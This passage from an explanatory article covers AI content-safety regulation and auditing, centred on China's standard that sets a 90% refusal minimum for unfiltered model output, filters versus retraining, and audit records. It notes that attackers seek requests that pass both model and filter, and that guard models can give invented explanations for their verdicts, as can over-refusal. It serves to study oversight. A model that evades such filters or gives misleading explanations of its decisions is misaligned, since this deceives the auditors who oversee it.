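The main text requires the 90% minimum, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. A model that refused everything would meet the first refusal rate but fail the second, which covers subjects such as China's history, beliefs and ethnic groups.

Between assessments, developers must also monitor inputs for attacks, deal promptly with safety problems, and keep backups and a recovery plan. They must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and those staff must follow national policy and analyse complaints. For a model that runs on a user's own device, the developer must update the keyword list whenever the device is online, and the device must keep safety logs.

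The standard requires the developer to reassess a model's safety after an "important" update, but doesn't define "important". Assessors check for a record of each reassessment. The requirement applies to updates to the model, so a weekly change to the keyword list apparently wouldn't trigger it, even if the change blocked thousands of harmless requests.

A model can pass overall while failing every question on one subject. Intellectual property could account for as few as 20 of the 2,000 questions, so failing all of them would lower the score by only about one percentage point. A pass would therefore give the studio that owns Brindle almost no evidence that the generator had stopped drawing him. It is also unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security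 and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation.

### Testing the model without its filters

The 90% minimum applies to what the model produces before anything else processes it, so a developer can't reach it by adding a filter. The reason for such a rule is easiest to see from a simple product:

prohibited share that users receive = prohibited share that the model produces × share that the filter misses.

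Suppose one model gives prohibited answers to 5% of test questions, and its filter misses 10% of them. Another gives prohibited answers to 50%, but its filter misses only 1%. Both services then give users prohibited answers 0.5% of the time. If both filters stop working, the rates rise to 5% and 50%. A test of the finished services couldn't distinguish them, but the second model would fail a test without its filter.

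Filters can stop working because of an outage, an unfamiliar language or a disguised request. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filter. The minimum limits the damage in each case, though only for requests like those in the test. An attacker will look for requests that get past both the model and the filter.

A system-level filter doesn't help a model meet the standard's 90% minimum, but retraining does. Adapters, activation steering and rules in the prompt probably help too, because they change what the model itself produces, but the standard doesn't address them. A developer in China therefore can't rely on a filter for every prohibition, even if a filter would be easier to change. It can still train the model to follow broad, stable prohibitions and use the keyword list for newly prohibited names.

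### What a full audit record holds

A developer may have to show, months later, which rule applied to one picture and whether the system followed it. Uber's guard logs each decision with the agent, the policy version, the time taken and the outcome. Together with the tests and approvals that precede a release, this covers most of what an auditor needs. For the day Brindle's licence begins, a full record might hold:

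| Part of the record | What it holds for Brindle |
|---|---|
| Rule text | The public and subscribers' policies in full, with the dates of approval, release and withdrawal |
| Versions | The exact generator and guard model, their settings, and any system prompt |
| Active modules | Which adapters and steering directions each type of account gets |
| Test results | Verdicts on the same pictures under both policies, the rate of missed prohibitions, and the rate of over-refusal |
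| Decisions | For each request, the time, type of account, policy version, verdict, and what the user received |
| Approvals | Who drafted the change, who approved it and why, and any rollback |

The Disney agreement showed that the dates need to come from the running system, not only from announcements. The over-refusal rate matters because outsiders, like the reporters who tested Sora, can rarely measure it.

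The five approaches supply different parts of this record:

| Approach | Is the rule readable? | What identifies the rule in force | What a log of one request can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No, only in separate documents | The version of the weights | Nothing about the rule beyond the output |
| Adapters | No, only in separate documents | The versions of the active modules | Which modules were active, and how strongly |
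| Activation steering | No, the rule is a set of numbers | The direction, strength and condition | Whether steering occurred, and how strongly |
| System-level filter | Yes, if it reads a written policy | The policy and the version of the filter | The verdict, and sometimes the rule it cites |
| Spec-conditioned training | Yes | The rule text and the version of the model | The output, and a written decision if the model produces one |

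No approach supplies test results or approvals, so the developer has to keep those separately. If the change was meant to remove the influence of training data, the developer must also keep evidence of the deletion procedure, because the weights alone cannot prove deletion.

Developers can't keep everything. Uber leaves users' messages out of its routine measurements. It redacts or shortens the samples it does keep, and deletes them after a fixed period. This protects users, but an auditor can't rerun a request whose text is gone. Having to delete an adapter also limits what an auditor can check. Once Brindle's developer deletes the adapter it trained on the studio's drawings, nobody can reproduce the pictures subscribers received during the licence. The developer should finish its tests and save the results before it deletes the adapter, and ask the studio which pictures it may keep as evidence.

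### Why a written explanation is not proof

Some guards give a reason for each verdict, but even a convincing reason may not be what determined the verdict, because a language model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text. The reason is therefore not necessarily the most important part of the record. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material. LPG cites a rule, but only after reasoning in numbers that nobody can read.

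Suppose a guard correctly blocks a subscriber's picture of Brindle with a bottle of rum and cites the applicable clause on alcohol. But the guard may block every picture of Brindle, and have cited alcohol only because the policy mentions it and the picture contains a bottle. In that case, an auditor who read the explanation would wrongly conclude that the guard was following the licence.

Even an accurate log entry can mislead readers about why a model refused. Enmo Safety's log records which keyword rules matched a prompt. Khan and colleagues compared attacks that matched a rule with attacks that didn't, and found no significant difference in how often the model gave an unsafe answer. A match followed by a refusal therefore doesn't show that the rule caused the refusal. But the two groups of attacks differed in content, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rules had no effect.

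A policy-flip test gives better evidence. If the auditor deletes the alcohol clause and the guard still blocks the picture, that clause did not determine the verdict, even if the explanation cited it. The test requires the exact policy and guard versions from the day of the decision, which is a strong reason to keep them.
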